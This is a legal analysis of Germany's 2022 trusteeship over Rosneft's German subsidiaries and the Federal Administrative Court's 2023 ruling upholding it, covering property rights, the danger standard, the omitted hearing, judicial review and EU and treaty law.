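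| Sale of Alpha's shares | Alpha can sell its 60% for €60 million. | Alpha can still sell, but the buyer cannot vote for now and offers only €50 million. |

If the repairs are worth what they cost, the dividend decision does Alpha little financial harm. Alpha receives €1.8 million in cash, and its 60% share of the €6 million kept in the business is worth €3.6 million, for a total of €5.4 million. It had €6 million before, and the €600,000 difference is its share of the trustee's costs. Alpha has mainly lost the choice between taking cash now and having a better depot later.

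Similarly, the money from selling the depot goes to Hafentank, not the state. If the trustee gets a fair price, Hafentank has €30 million in cash instead of a depot worth €30 million, and both shareholdings are worth as much as before.

Alpha's real loss is the €10 million discount on its shares. That loss becomes final only if Alpha sells during the trusteeship, and Alpha would receive compensation for it only if the burden went beyond the social obligation of property. An owner who needs to sell at once could therefore lose a lot, though one who can wait until its voting rights are restored may lose very little.

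Beta gets the repairs it wanted, but it has no more say than Alpha. The Rosneft order covered all the votes in each company, and a similar order would also take the vote from a minority shareholder who had done nothing to endanger supply. This issue did not come up in Rosneft's case because each company had only one shareholder.

### Regulatory orders, insolvency and expropriation

When a regulator orders a company to do something, the company's owners stay in charge of doing it. Under a German critical-infrastructure act (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), authorities can order an operator to submit a plan for correcting defects and to carry it out within a reasonable time. Ignoring such an order can cost the operator up to €200,000. Such orders work well when the authority knows what is wrong and the company has some interest in fixing it.

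The ministry had no legal power to order Rosneft's German companies to upgrade the pipeline and sign new supply contracts, and the court thought such orders would have worked less well than a trusteeship. Officials would have needed to issue many orders without knowing the business well enough to target them properly. They would also have had to enforce each one separately, while managers loyal to the owners could undo its effect with their next decision. A trustee sees the company from inside and can change course without issuing a new order each time.

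An insolvency administrator also takes control of a company while its owners keep their shares. But a court appoints the administrator because the company cannot pay its debts, will soon be unable to, or owes more than it owns. The administrator works primarily for the creditors and can close the business if that gets them more money. A trustee under section 17 works to secure the energy supply, and creditors can still demand payment as usual.

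Two witnesses said Rosneft's German companies had more than €1 billion in liquid funds in August 2022. But banks might have stopped handling their payments, and a company that cannot pay wages or freight bills can collapse even with plenty of money in its accounts. As early as March 2022, the ministry had considered waiting for an insolvency, but it preferred a trusteeship, which could begin before the business broke down.

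Expropriation takes the property itself, for a public purpose and with compensation. *Handlungsspielräume von Bund und Ländern bei Energieversorgungskrisen* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, treats trusteeship, capital measures (which Germany used to nationalise SEFE), asset transfers and expropriation as four separate powers under the Act.

In Rosneft's case, the ministry saw a practical advantage in letting the company keep its shares. A June 2022 decision paper concluded that expropriation would bring no major benefits and would increase the risk of Russian retaliation. Officials hoped to supply Schwedt with Kazakh oil, and they thought Russia would have an economic interest in letting the oil through as long as Rosneft still owned its share of the business.

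Because the trusteeship left Rosneft as an owner, Poland refused to allow extra oil deliveries through the port of Gdańsk. The ministry accepted this because the route would have provided only about 4% of the oil. Both governments evidently thought ownership of the shares mattered, even if the owner could not vote.

### Why the court called it a limit on property

German constitutional law distinguishes between laws that take property and laws that define its content and limits. The state must compensate for a taking, but it can usually limit property without compensation if the limit is proportionate. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht held that section 17 limits property rather than taking it, and most of its reasons depend on what the owner keeps.

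The court first reasoned that Section 17 does not take the shares, in whole or in part, and forbids the trustee to transfer them. It only restricts how the owner may exercise the rights attached to them. This is hard to dispute for the shares themselves, but the votes go to a federal agency, which uses them for a public purpose. That looks more like an acquisition than an ordinary restriction does. The court answered that the agency receives only the power to exercise the votes, and only for a limited time.

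The court also relied on the limits to the agency's powers as trustee. The agency may do only what is needed to secure the company's contribution to supply. But the owner may find it hard to check whether the agency stays within those limits. Rosneft's holding companies asked for a full account of the agency's instructions and the managers' actions. The court rejected the request as inadmissible because the information could not improve their legal position in the case.

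The judges said the core of property is that the owner must be able to benefit from a thing and, in principle, to dispose of it. They found that section 17 preserves this core because shareholders can still sell their stake and keep their subscription rights, which let them buy new shares when the company issues them. The rule on asset transfers protects the company's ability to earn a return.

The owner can still sell its shares, but that right is worth less than before. The order covers all the votes attached to the shares, so a buyer would presumably have to wait to use them too. The owner can also lose its subscription rights. Section 17a, which parliament added after the Rosneft order, lets the ministry increase a company's capital during a trusteeship and exclude existing shareholders from buying the new shares. If it does, it has to pay compensation.

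Dividends are the weakest part of this argument. Rosneft could not get its profits out of Germany, but the court attributed this to EU sanctions, which had applied before the trusteeship and independently of it. That was correct in 2022, but shareholders in a GmbH vote on what happens to the profit. If the sanctions had been lifted, the trustee would still have decided whether Rosneft received a dividend. The trusteeship leaves the company able to earn money but takes away the owner's say over when to receive any of it.

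How much a trusteeship leaves the owner therefore depends on why the owner held the shares. A pension fund with a small stake mostly wants income and a good price when it sells, and its votes rarely decide anything. Rosneft wanted more. One of its German managers testified that the parent seemed to regard the Druzhba pipeline and the Schwedt refinery as a package, and might lose interest in the refinery if it could not deliver crude there. The court described the Luxembourg company's position as more than a capital investment, because it carried decisive influence over the business. An owner like that may lose most of the use of its shares when it loses the votes.

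The court accepted such a deep intrusion largely because it was short. It called the exclusion from voting a considerable interference with business freedom, but found that the six-month limit kept it within narrow bounds. It also rejected the claim that the order amounted to expropriation under the German-Soviet investment treaty of 1989, which still applies to Russia. A measure counts as expropriation only if it removes the owner's essential powers more than temporarily and leaves hardly more than the "shell" of ownership. The judges added that a long enough series of renewals could meet that test.

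## How much danger the state had to show

The ministry could take Rosneft's voting rights only if the German companies were in concrete danger of failing to perform their tasks. Rosneft denied this, arguing that both companies had done their job until the day of the order and that their trouble with business partners was limited to isolated cases. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht heard five witnesses in March 2023 and dismissed Rosneft's lawsuit on 14 March. This ended the first dispute over the new instrument, according to the government's law firm, Redeker Sellner Dahs (*Redeker defends trusteeship over German Rosneft subsidiaries for Federal Government*, 2023).

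The judges found that two things endangered the companies in mid-September 2022, and that either alone would have been enough. Russia might stop delivering oil, which the companies had not prepared for, and banks and insurers might stop dealing with them.

### The test

The court took its definition of danger from the general German law on averting dangers, citing one of its own rulings from 1974. A danger exists if, without intervention, the company's contribution to the energy supply is sufficiently likely to fall by more than an insignificant amount, even if the company is not close to collapse.

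The expected drop must also threaten security of supply, which the court defined as a sufficient, reliable and continuous supply of energy. Officials must consider how large an area a shortage would affect, how many people live there and how long it would last. They can act before a shortage begins.

The judges asked only whether the forecast was reasonable given what the ministry knew or could have known when it issued the order in September 2022. Whether the forecast later came true did not affect whether it was lawful. There was little time to see if it would, because the trustee stopped the purchases of Russian crude at the end of the year and Russia then had little left to cut off.

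The court held that it does not matter why a company's contribution falls, or whether anyone acted unlawfully. An owner can therefore lose its voting rights because its company's bank is too cautious. This is harsh on the owner, but it follows from the purpose of the section, because a fuel shortage harms a region whether or not the refinery's owner is at fault.

The court used a sliding scale to decide whether harm was "sufficiently likely". The graver the possible harm, the less probable it had to be. Because a secure energy supply is so important, the judges set only low requirements for how likely the harm had to be, but they said a bare possibility was not enough.

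The court applied this leniency twice, once to the companies' failure and once to its effect on supply. Suppose an official puts the chance of a long oil cut-off at 30%, and the chance that a cut-off would leave the region short of fuel at 50%. The chance of a shortage is then only 15%, even though each figure sounds substantial on its own. The court gave no figures and did not ask the ministry for any, so it is hard to say how low a chance it would accept.

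The scale applies beyond oil and would help any government that fears a rare but very grave harm, including one from an advanced AI model. The government would still have to point to facts that make the harm likely to some degree, and it could not make up for missing facts by describing a worse disaster.

### What a failure at Schwedt would have meant

The state can act on a lower probability of harm when the harm would be grave, so the severity of losing the Schwedt refinery mattered a lot. A refinery needs a minimum flow of crude to run safely. According to an expert report in the ministry's files, the existing pipeline from Rostock could just about deliver that minimum, or might fall slightly short. Stored oil could fill the gap only briefly.

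The Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz explained in its order why other refineries could not easily step in. The railways were busy, tank wagons were scarce across Europe, and low water was delaying river barges. The refinery at Leuna, also in eastern Germany, was expected to run at only about 75% of capacity the following year. The ministry warned of price spikes, a shortage of bitumen for road building, and risks to the jet fuel supply at Berlin's airport and to district heating in the town of Schwedt.

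The judges described the harm in more drastic terms, citing homes and schools without heating and ambulances and fire engines without fuel. They noted that the constitution obliges the state to protect life and health, and that Rosneft had not argued that other suppliers could reliably make up the loss.

Rosneft also sued over the first extension of the trusteeship, and in December 2023 the court ordered the ministry to hand over unredacted reports on how far tank wagons could replace Schwedt's output. One of the reports dates from 29 September 2022, two weeks after the original trusteeship order. The judges said in the December order, *Vorlage geschwärzter Unterlagen; Verlängerung der Treuhandverwaltung* (2023), that if others could easily replace the refinery's contribution, the conditions of section 17 would probably not be met. So even though the threshold for probability is low, the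 state must still prove how bad the harm would be.

### The risk of an oil cut-off

The evidence for a cut-off included interruptions to both gas and oil deliveries. Gas deliveries through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline had shrunk since mid-June 2022 and stopped on 31 August. From 4 to 10 August, no Russian crude came through the southern branch of the Druzhba pipeline. That branch supplies Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, while the Schwedt refinery is on the northern branch.

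A one-week interruption on another branch is fairly weak evidence, and the court did not discuss its cause. The gas cut-off was stronger evidence because it showed that a Russian state company might permanently stop deliveries to Germany. Rosneft's lawyers had conceded in a brief that an interruption of the oil supply had a certain probability. The judges considered that probability high enough given the possible harm.

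A cut-off endangers supply only if the refinery has no other source of crude, so the court also examined what the companies had done to prepare. Upgrading the pipeline from Rostock was estimated to cost about €400 million and take two to three years. On 26 July 2022, the companies' new managing director told the ministry that the Russian parent would not oppose the upgrade if the German government paid for all of it. He later testified that he would have been willing to spend about €15 million, less than 4% of the estimated cost, on preliminary work without asking Moscow.

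The companies had also become more eager to keep buying Russian oil over the summer. In late June their lawyers still said that only the date of a possible embargo mattered to them. In July the new managing director pushed to keep buying Russian crude beyond the end of the year. He told the court that he had wanted five or six more months for the transition to limit the losses. But buying crude from elsewhere took at least three months' notice, so a company that intended to switch by January had to start looking by the end of September.

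Rosneft could correctly reply that hardly any owner would volunteer €400 million for a pipeline whose main use was to replace its own oil. But this supports the ministry's case, because the companies could act rationally and still leave the region without a second source of crude.

### The signs of capital withdrawal

The ministry finally acted because of reports in August that Rosneft was trying to get money out of the German companies. After the attempt to liquidate Gazprom Germania, officials feared a repeat. The judges also took the reports as a sign that Rosneft would soon stop deliveries, since it would lose little by doing so once it had its money out.

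Some of the reports looked different once the witnesses had testified:

| What reached the ministry in August 2022 | What emerged in court |
|---|---|
| 15 August: a confidential tip that the owners want to withdraw capital through long-term prepayments | An East Asian company had asked for advances on five of eight oil deliveries. The managers refused because they had no assurance that the oil would arrive. |
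| 15 August: staff have received three months' salary in advance and will get nothing more during that time | Rosneft called the payments bonuses. The judges did not believe this and attributed them to a bank's decision to drop the companies. |
| 19 August: the parent asks for earlier payment, "to ensure" uninterrupted deliveries | The parent had asked about prepayments or more frequent payments. The finance director said the company had refused for tax reasons. |
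| 29 August: the parent expects advances of up to half a year, about €1.8 billion | The companies had more than €1 billion in cash. They had discussed several ways of transferring money to the parent, but none proved workable. |

The €1.8 billion was six months of oil at about €300 million a month, and the ministry believed it was all the cash Rosneft Deutschland had. That sum rested on reports from inside the companies. In its written request of 19 August, the parent asked for much less. Rosneft Deutschland normally paid by the middle of the month after delivery. The parent now wanted payment for the whole month in the middle of the delivery month, so the company would have paid about €150 million in advance for two weeks of oil.

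The judges read the 19 August request as a threat to interrupt deliveries. The ministry official who testified hardly saw a threat in it, even when shown the text in court. He had worried more about overcompliance and the parallel with Gazprom Germania.

The dates raise a problem for the court's explanation of the advance salaries. Two witnesses said the bank gave notice at the end of August or in early September, but the ministry had heard about the payments by 15 August. The staff may have known earlier that the bank wanted to leave. If the salaries were paid early because of the bank, they were evidence of overcompliance rather than of an owner emptying the accounts.

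None of this was enough to overturn the order. The test is what a reasonable official could conclude in September. Several warnings had arrived within two weeks, some from inside the companies, and they were hard to ignore after what had happened at Gazprom Germania. The managers had so far refused harmful payments, but they were bound by the owners' instructions, and the judges doubted that they could have held out for long. Because the managers might soon give in, the court also accepted that the ministry could act without first hearing the owners.

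The published order gives overcompliance and the risk of a cut-off as its reasons and does not mention capital withdrawal. The ministry may have wanted to protect its informants, but anyone who read only the order could not have known what had prompted it.

### Banks, insurers and other partners

The evidence for overcompliance was stronger, because much of it came from the companies themselves. In March 2022 their main bank stopped crediting customers' payments to their accounts. The ministry then wrote a letter of comfort to inform business partners that EU sanctions did not cover the German companies. Three witnesses agreed that this helped for a while. By mid-July the trouble was growing again.

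In July, a late freight payment delayed the unloading of an oil tanker. The companies had sent the money through two banks, but the recipient's bank spent weeks on compliance checks and did not credit it until mid-August.

By September the companies had two main banks left. One still transferred wages and social security contributions, but only because the law required it to, and it had announced that it would stop serving them at the end of the year. The other had cancelled a €100 million credit line, and had processed wages in a test run but had no contract to do so regularly. The companies could provide the bank guarantees they needed for Germany's oil stockpiling association only indirectly, through a third bank, in Luxembourg.

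On 6 September the ministry received a confidential email saying that an industrial insurer would no longer cover the Schwedt refinery. A ministry official testified that this concerned liability insurance, and that the refinery's managers intended to resign at once if they lost it. He had heard this from his staff. Rosneft countered with a message from one of the refinery's managers, but the manager had been answering a question about fire insurance.

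The ministry's order listed more difficulties. The companies' auditors had refused to audit their accounts, spare parts and chemicals were hard to get, and employees were looking for other jobs. At the Bayernoil refinery, Rosneft Deutschland could not find enough hauliers to collect its products, so tanks filled up and production slowed for the other owners too. From 10 October, EU law would also bar public bodies from keeping contracts with the two companies while Russian shareholders controlled them. *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH*, a later account by the trustee, the Bundesnetzagentur, also gives the departure of business partners as the reason for the trusteeship.

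The companies' managers were less alarmed. The finance director thought the payment problems had not seriously affected the business. The managing director called them considerable but not critical, and said he would see a "red light" only when no promising solution was left. The judges answered that the companies had to take greater risks than usual. The court wrote in its press release, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über deutsche Rosneft-Töchter ist rechtmäßig* (2023), that the companies' workarounds did not sufficiently guarantee a reliable supply.

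This seems right. A manager can reasonably carry on until the last option fails, since managers are used to solving problems late, but a ministry responsible for a region's fuel would by then have no time left to act.

A ministry paper of 29 June recommended a prompt trusteeship because of overcompliance, but the chancellor ordered officials to wait until it was clear whether gas would flow through Nord Stream 1 again. The trusteeship followed eleven weeks after the paper. The government evidently thought it could tolerate the danger for a time, at least while it feared that Germany would lose more gas if it acted.

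### Why milder measures would not do

The ministry had to choose the mildest of the equally effective measures. The obvious milder alternative to trusteeship was a second letter of comfort, since the companies had asked for one and the first had eased their problems for months. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht held that another letter would have been less effective because the companies' partners feared Rosneft's control, which a letter would not have ended.

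Nobody tested this, but later practice supports the court. In a letter of comfort based on the trusteeship, Rosneft Deutschland (2025) assures business partners that the owners can no longer give instructions and that the Federal Network Agency prevents an uncontrolled outflow of funds. Such a letter can offer more assurance than a legal opinion on sanctions. By March 2026, partners also needed the trusteeship for legal reasons. Rosneft Deutschland (2026) explains that EU law would prohibit business with the companies without a trusteeship or a similar "firewall".

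A trusteeship over the Schwedt refinery alone would have left Rosneft more of its property. The ministry rejected it because the companies' other holdings would have stayed unprotected, including the Bavarian refinery with the full tanks. The court also rejected it, because the trouble with banks and insurers affected central parts of the business. A trustee at Schwedt could not have paid Rosneft Deutschland's freight bills. Officials had also considered a trusteeship over the Rostock pipeline alone, but thought the law did not allow it.

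Individual orders would not have brought back any banks either, and the court thought managers loyal to the owners could easily undo them. The court also rejected relying on the national oil reserve, which exists for unforeseen shortages. Keeping the reserve for that purpose is sensible, because it would eventually run out while the pipeline still needed two to three years of work.

The judges did not discuss whether the state could have secured the pipeline upgrade by paying for it, without also taking the votes. Rosneft's managing director had said in July that the parent would accept the upgrade if the state paid. When the government announced the trusteeship in September, it promised to provide the €400 million itself, according to the Bundesregierung's *Federal Government places Rosneft Deutschland under trust management*.

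If the oil cut-off had been the only danger, the ministry would have faced a serious objection that public money might have bought the same pipeline with Rosneft still in charge. The ministry could have answered that an owner who wants to sell its own crude may agree to an upgrade and then delay it, but it would have needed evidence for that. The objection is weaker against the second danger, overcompliance with sanctions, because paying for a pipeline would not have persuaded an insurer to cover a refinery controlled by Rosneft. The order therefore seems easier to defend as a response to overcompliance than as a response to the cut-off.

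### The claim of a disguised embargo

Rosneft's strongest objection was that the ministry wanted to ban Russian oil and used the trusteeship to do it. *German fiduciary administration over Rosneft subsidiaries* (2023), a note by the law firm Reed Smith, lists this as one of Rosneft's three main arguments. The other two were the lack of a hearing and the ministry's alleged failure to meet the conditions of section 17.

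In late May 2022, EU governments agreed on a sixth package of sanctions. It exempted oil delivered by pipeline, but Germany declared in the minutes that it would give up Russian pipeline oil from the following year. Such a declaration does not bind private companies. Under the German constitution, the state needs a law to restrict imports, and Rosneft said there was none.

Rosneft had several pieces of evidence. In an internal note of 5 August, the ministry wrote that a trustee could instruct Rosneft Deutschland to stop buying Russian oil. In early May, Habeck had said that Germany would of course harm itself, which fits an embargo better than an effort to secure supply. And on 15 December the Federal Network Agency instructed the company to stop buying Russian crude, just as the note had described.

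The court answered the claim that the embargo was the aim mainly by pointing to the timing. The ministry first considered a trusteeship in March, when the companies themselves were warning of insolvency and more than two months before the declaration on pipeline oil. It issued the order more than three months after the declaration, following the reports of capital withdrawal. The chancellor's instruction to wait would have made little sense if the embargo had been the aim.

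The judges read the August note as urging the company to order Kazakh crude soon, because contracts took months to arrange and waiting for the expected ban might leave too little time. The ministry still assumed that a German or EU law would follow. The judges thought the agency had probably held off on the December instruction to see whether new rules would come and whether other oil was available.

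This is convincing for September. Overcompliance was real and the companies had reported it themselves, so an official looking for a pretext would hardly have needed to invent a danger. The order also openly stated the aim of making Schwedt independent of Russian oil.

The court's answer gives weaker support to the December instruction. A trustee protecting a refinery against a cut-off has to find a second source of crude, but does not have to give up the first while the oil is still flowing. The Rostock upgrade was years away and the existing line could barely keep the refinery running, so ending Russian deliveries early could make supply less secure. The agency might have replied that banks and insurers would remain nervous as long as the companies bought from Russia, or that an orderly switch was safer than a sudden stop. The court did not need to examine either argument, because Rosneft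 had challenged the September order rather than the instruction. Rosneft's request to undo everything the trustee had done failed along with its main claim.

The judges also gave some weight to the government's own plans. They faulted the companies for wanting to keep buying Russian oil when they had to expect an embargo by the end of the year. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the government announced that it would end the imports, and a company's reluctance to prepare for that then helped to show that supply was at risk. The circularity is limited because the court based its forecast on a cut-off by Russia, but a government can still add to the case for a trusteeship by announcing a ban it has not yet enacted.

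The judgment therefore gives an owner more protection against an invented danger than against a real one that also suits the government's other plans. Once the ministry had proved the danger, its wish to be rid of Russian oil did not make the order unlawful. In a lawsuit over the instruction itself, the question would have been whether a trustee may end a profitable line of business for such a reason. Verfassungsblog's *Rosneft am Ende?* (2023), published two days after the ruling, described many points of constitutional, EU and international law as still open.

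## Acting without a hearing, and judicial review afterwards

The ministry took Rosneft's voting rights without first hearing the owners, and Rosneft argued that this alone made the order unlawful. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht agreed that the owners had not had a proper hearing but excused the omission. Rosneft could therefore answer the ministry's evidence only in court, after it had lost control.

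### The duty to hear those affected

Section 28 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general German statute on how authorities make decisions, requires an authority to let people comment on the relevant facts before it issues an order that interferes with their rights. The authority must announce the specific order it intends, clearly enough that they can tell what to comment on, why, and what decision to expect.

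The ministry said it had met this duty through its continuous contact with Rosneft's German companies. It had discussed a trusteeship with their representatives, including at a meeting on 26 July 2022. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht objected that nobody in the talks could tell that the ministry intended to order a trusteeship and was not just considering one. It also objected that the ministry had spoken only to people from Rosneft Deutschland, although the order took voting rights from the owners in Luxembourg and Moscow.

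The second fault matters because managers and owners have different information and interests. Some of the August warnings about the parent company came from inside the German companies. The parent could have explained its payment request, or offered to hold off on large payments for a few months. Several of the reports also looked different once witnesses had testified, and a hearing is the usual way to learn this before acting.

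### Why the court excused the omission

An authority may skip the hearing if there is imminent danger (*Gefahr im Verzug*), meaning that even the shortest notice would very probably make the order come too late to achieve its purpose. Courts look at what the authority knew at the time, but they apply the exception strictly because the right to be heard is a basic principle of fair procedure. This test is more demanding than the one for the trusteeship itself, where the court set only low requirements for the probability of harm.

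The court started from signs that Rosneft was trying to withdraw capital. The ministry feared that, with even a few days' notice, Rosneft would instruct its German companies to make ruinous payments and would threaten to stop deliveries if they refused. The trustee would then have taken over companies that could no longer pay for oil. The attempt to liquidate Gazprom Germania in April made this fear more reasonable.

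The judges did not think that EU sanctions restricting payments to Russia had removed the danger, because the ministry had indications of attempts to get around them. They also accepted that officials had not asked the companies whether the tip-offs were true. At the July meeting, Rosneft Deutschland's management had warned that a trusteeship carried a high risk of Russian countermeasures, so asking might have provoked them. Trust had also declined since the arrival of a new managing director, who reportedly had close contact with the leadership in Moscow.

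The ministry had been considering a trusteeship since late March, which weakens this argument. If officials could prepare an order for months and then claim urgency, the duty to hear people would offer little protection. The court's reasoning still partly holds, because the danger came from giving the parent company notice rather than from a shortage of time. An earlier hearing would have given the parent longer to move the money.

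This reasoning could be used to deny a hearing to almost any owner who can move assets quickly, but it requires evidence that the owner is likely to do so. Waiting improved the ministry's legal position, because it received its first tip-offs in mid-August and would have found omitting the hearing much harder to justify in July.

Rosneft also presumably knew by late July that a trusteeship was possible, since the ministry had discussed one with its managers. Yet the companies had more than €1 billion in August. If knowing this was enough to make the parent empty the accounts, it had already had some time to do so. The ministry could reply that a possible trusteeship is less alarming than one with a date. It could also point to an email of 4 August, nine days after the meeting, about paying out profits early. But Rosneft produced that email only during the lawsuit, so it can't have influenced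 the September decision.

The ministry could instead have ordered a trusteeship for a few weeks, heard the owners during that time and then decided whether to continue. Section 17 sets a maximum of six months but no minimum, and a short order would have protected the cash in the meantime. The ministry used the full period because the engineering for the Rostock pipeline would take about six months. That gave it reason to expect a long trusteeship, but did not justify committing to one before hearing the owners. The court did not discuss the option of a shorter initial order.

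A short first order would also suit other cases in which surprise matters. An AI developer warned of a takeover could copy its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to computers abroad. That risk would justify taking control without a hearing, but hardly keeping it for six months before the developer can respond.

The ministry recorded its reasons for skipping the hearing in a detailed internal memo of 1 September. The published order referred only briefly to the public interest, which the court called sufficient. Even if the court had decided otherwise, Rosneft might not have recovered its voting rights, because German law generally lets an authority make up for a missed hearing during a lawsuit, and the ministry argued that it had done so.

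### How fast the state moved

The order changed who controlled the companies almost at once, but the ministry had taken nearly six months to reach it.

| Date | Event | Days since the first memo |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2022 | A ministry memo considers a trusteeship | 0 |
| 12 May | The Bundestag passes section 17 | 48 |
| 29 June | A decision paper recommends a prompt trusteeship | 96 |
| 26 July | The ministry discusses the option with the companies | 123 |
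| 15 August | The first tip-offs about capital withdrawal arrive | 143 |
| 1 September | A memo sets out why officials should skip the hearing | 160 |
| 14 September | The ministry issues the order | 173 |
| 13 October | Rosneft sues | 202 |
| 22 February 2023 | The court holds its first hearing | 334 |
| 14 March | The court dismisses the suit | 354 |
| 15 March | The order expires | 355 |

Legal drafting does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The ministry acted against Gazprom Germania three days after the liquidation resolution, using a statute that fitted the case less well. With Rosneft, it had to wait first for parliament to create the power and later for the chancellor's permission. The notes of the chancellor's instruction to wait are filed between ministry papers dated 15 and 26 July, so officials probably received it around then.

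The chancellor had tied the decision to gas deliveries through Nord Stream 1. They stopped completely on 31 August, and the memo on skipping the hearing is dated the next day. The court named the tip-offs as the trigger for the order, and they may well have been, but the end of deliveries had also removed much of the reason to wait. The date of the order therefore fits a political decision about retaliation at least as well as a sudden fear for the companies' cash.

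Thirty days passed between the first tip-offs and the order, so the ministry had time for a one-week hearing. Its defence for not holding one depends entirely on what the parent company would have done during that week.

The court heard the case on 22 February and 7, 8 and 9 March and decided it 152 days after Rosneft sued (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2023), which was quick for a case with five witnesses. When it ruled, the trusteeship had only one day left, and the government extended it the next day. A win for Rosneft would have mattered mainly because the ministry could hardly have renewed the trusteeship for reasons a court had just rejected.

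### One court as first and last instance

A challenge to a federal order normally starts in a local administrative court and may go through a higher administrative court to the Bundesverwaltungsgericht in Leipzig. The judges there usually accept the lower courts' findings of fact and examine only the law. Under Section 17, disputes over a trusteeship go straight to Leipzig. Rosneft's suit against the February 2026 order, which has a different legal basis, went instead to the Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg, according to osna.fm's *Rosneft Sues German Government Over Control of PCK Refinery*.

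In 2023 the same five judges therefore heard the witnesses, decided whom to believe and interpreted a new statute for the first time. Their decision was final, as Reed Smith noted. There is a good case for this arrangement when a measure lasts six months, since three rounds of litigation could easily take years, but it means nobody can correct a mistake about the facts. For instance, the judges believed an official who had heard from his staff that the Schwedt refinery was losing its liability insurance. If an appeal had been available, Rosneft could have asked another court to reconsider that hearsay.

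Because no appeal was possible, the court recorded the witnesses' personal details but made no transcript of what they said about the case. German procedure allows this because no higher court will need the record. The published judgment replaces the names of witnesses and banks with letters. People outside the courtroom know the testimony only through the judges' summary, which makes it hard to check how the judges weighed it.

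Secrecy limited the written evidence too. An authority may withhold or black out documents if disclosure would harm the public interest, and a special panel of judges can review a refusal. In the dispute over the first extension, the court did order the ministry to hand over unredacted reports. But a plaintiff who needs such a document may spend much of a six-month trusteeship trying to get it.

An owner who wins in court may still have to live with some of the consequences of what the trustee did. When the court annuls an order, Section 17(6) allows it to limit the annulment's effects on legal acts that others have based on the order, which protects people who relied on those acts. The judges did not decide whether this rule is compatible with higher law, because Rosneft had lost anyway.

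### Who may sue

At first Rosneft's two German companies sued alongside their owners, but they withdrew on 15 February 2023, a week before the first hearing. By then the Federal Network Agency, as trustee, could give the companies' managers instructions. A trustee with that power can presumably make a company drop its lawsuit against the trusteeship. It is unclear whether the agency did so, but the risk makes it important that owners can sue in their own name.

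The ministry argued that these owners could not challenge the trusteeship in court, because the Russian state controlled them. The court disagreed. German company law gives shareholders their votes, and section 17 allows the state to take over those votes only under certain conditions, which exist at least partly to protect the owners. Neither law distinguishes between German and foreign owners, or between private and state-owned ones. Anyone whose legal rights the state restricts can therefore ask a court whether the state followed the statute.

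Judicial review was the most valuable protection Rosneft received. It let a company controlled by a hostile government question German officials in a German court about their motives. It also gave the ministry a reason to document its decision carefully, because the ministry had to expect that judges would read the file.

### Who has constitutional rights

A company that can sue cannot necessarily invoke every constitutional right. The Moscow company, based outside the EU, had only procedural rights. EU law can extend German constitutional rights to companies based in other member states. The court thought this possible for the Luxembourg company, even if it was a mere letterbox, because its German subsidiary did real business.

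State control was the larger reason to doubt that the companies could rely on constitutional rights. Those rights protect private freedom, and the judges reasoned that a company in which private shareholders are only a minority does not serve that purpose. To reach a Russian majority in the Rosneft parent, they added the 10.36% held by two Rosneft group companies to the 40.4% held by a company wholly owned by the Russian state. This looks circular, because it treats Rosneft's own subsidiaries as state-controlled in order to show that the state controls Rosneft. But the result does not depend on this step, because the court held that shares owned by different states can be counted together, and the Russian state company and Qatar's investment company already held 58.86% between them.

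The Constitutional Court made an exception in 2016, in its ruling on Germany's exit from nuclear power. It allowed a subsidiary of the Swedish state company Vattenfall to invoke property rights, because a statute had interfered with them directly and no ordinary court could provide a remedy. Rosneft could sue under ordinary law in Leipzig, so the exception did not help it.

The judges left the question open and considered the order justified either way, so a private owner would probably have lost this case too.

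### EU law and the 1989 treaty

The Luxembourg company relied on the EU's freedom of establishment, the right to set up and run businesses in other member states. The court accepted that this freedom covers a sole shareholder with decisive influence, but found that the order did not restrict it, because the order did not discriminate and set no conditions for entering the market. The court considered any effect on a decision to invest in Germany too uncertain and indirect to count as a restriction.

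That is doubtful, because the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly objected to special state rights in companies on the grounds that they may deter investors, and the prospect of losing all their votes may deter investors too. Unlike those permanent rights, a trusteeship requires a danger and ends after a fixed time. The restriction might still have been lawful, since the German judges considered it proportionate.

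A national court of last instance generally has to refer an unclear question of EU law to the Court of Justice, but the Leipzig judges decided the point themselves. A referral usually takes more than a year, so the answer would have come long after the order expired. A Verfassungsblog post suggested that the judgment might have settled the questions of administrative law, but not those of EU law.

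The German-Soviet investment treaty of 1989 covers only investors from the two treaty states, so it did not protect the Luxembourg company or its shares in Rosneft Deutschland, the larger business. The Moscow company could rely on the treaty only for RN Refining & Marketing, which it owned directly. Rosneft's corporate structure therefore allowed a possible claim under EU law over Rosneft Deutschland and a claim under the treaty over RN Refining & Marketing, but not both claims over either company.

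Apart from expropriation, the court considered whether Germany had treated the Moscow company unfairly. It found that Germany had treated the company no worse than it treated investors from other non-EU countries. The treaty allows Germany to favour EU investors, and under its protocol, measures needed for public security do not count as discrimination. The judges cited a 1998 Stockholm arbitration award for the rule that a series of renewals may add up to expropriation. In that case, the German businessman Franz Sedelmayer had won against Russia under the same treaty.

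### Claims after the judgment

Rosneft's lawyers at the firm Malmendier Legal then announced a first step towards a constitutional complaint, according to Reuters' *Russia's Rosneft takes first step for constitutional lawsuit against German trusteeship*. This was probably a complaint to the Leipzig court. A party that believes a final judgment ignored its arguments normally has to complain to the court that issued it before going to the Constitutional Court. Even the Moscow company could do this, because the right to be heard in court does not depend on where a company is based.

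The case history of the Leipzig judgment lists a Constitutional Court chamber decision of 20 November 2024 (1 BvR 2268/23). A chamber of three judges can reject a complaint, or uphold it if earlier rulings have already settled the decisive question. The complaint evidently did not overturn the judgment, since Rosneft Deutschland still referred business partners to the ruling on the trusteeship's legality in March 2026. A chamber decision cannot replace a ruling by one of the court's two eight-judge senates, so the senates have probably not yet ruled on the main constitutional arguments about section 17.

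In April 2023 Rosneft's attorney, Malmendier, told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that Rosneft had also filed a claim with the ministry for losses during the first six months. The Act reserves compensation for owners who can invoke the constitutional right to property, so the question the judges had left open could decide whether the Luxembourg company receives anything. Rosneft also sued over later extensions, but the parties had the proceedings on the first two paused, Nordot reported.

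In a presentation on Rosneft's options, Malmendier Legal listed international arbitration alongside German courts, EU remedies and international law. Rosneft does not appear to have started an arbitration over the trusteeship. It may have seen little point in one while it still owned the shares and the treaty covered only the smaller company.

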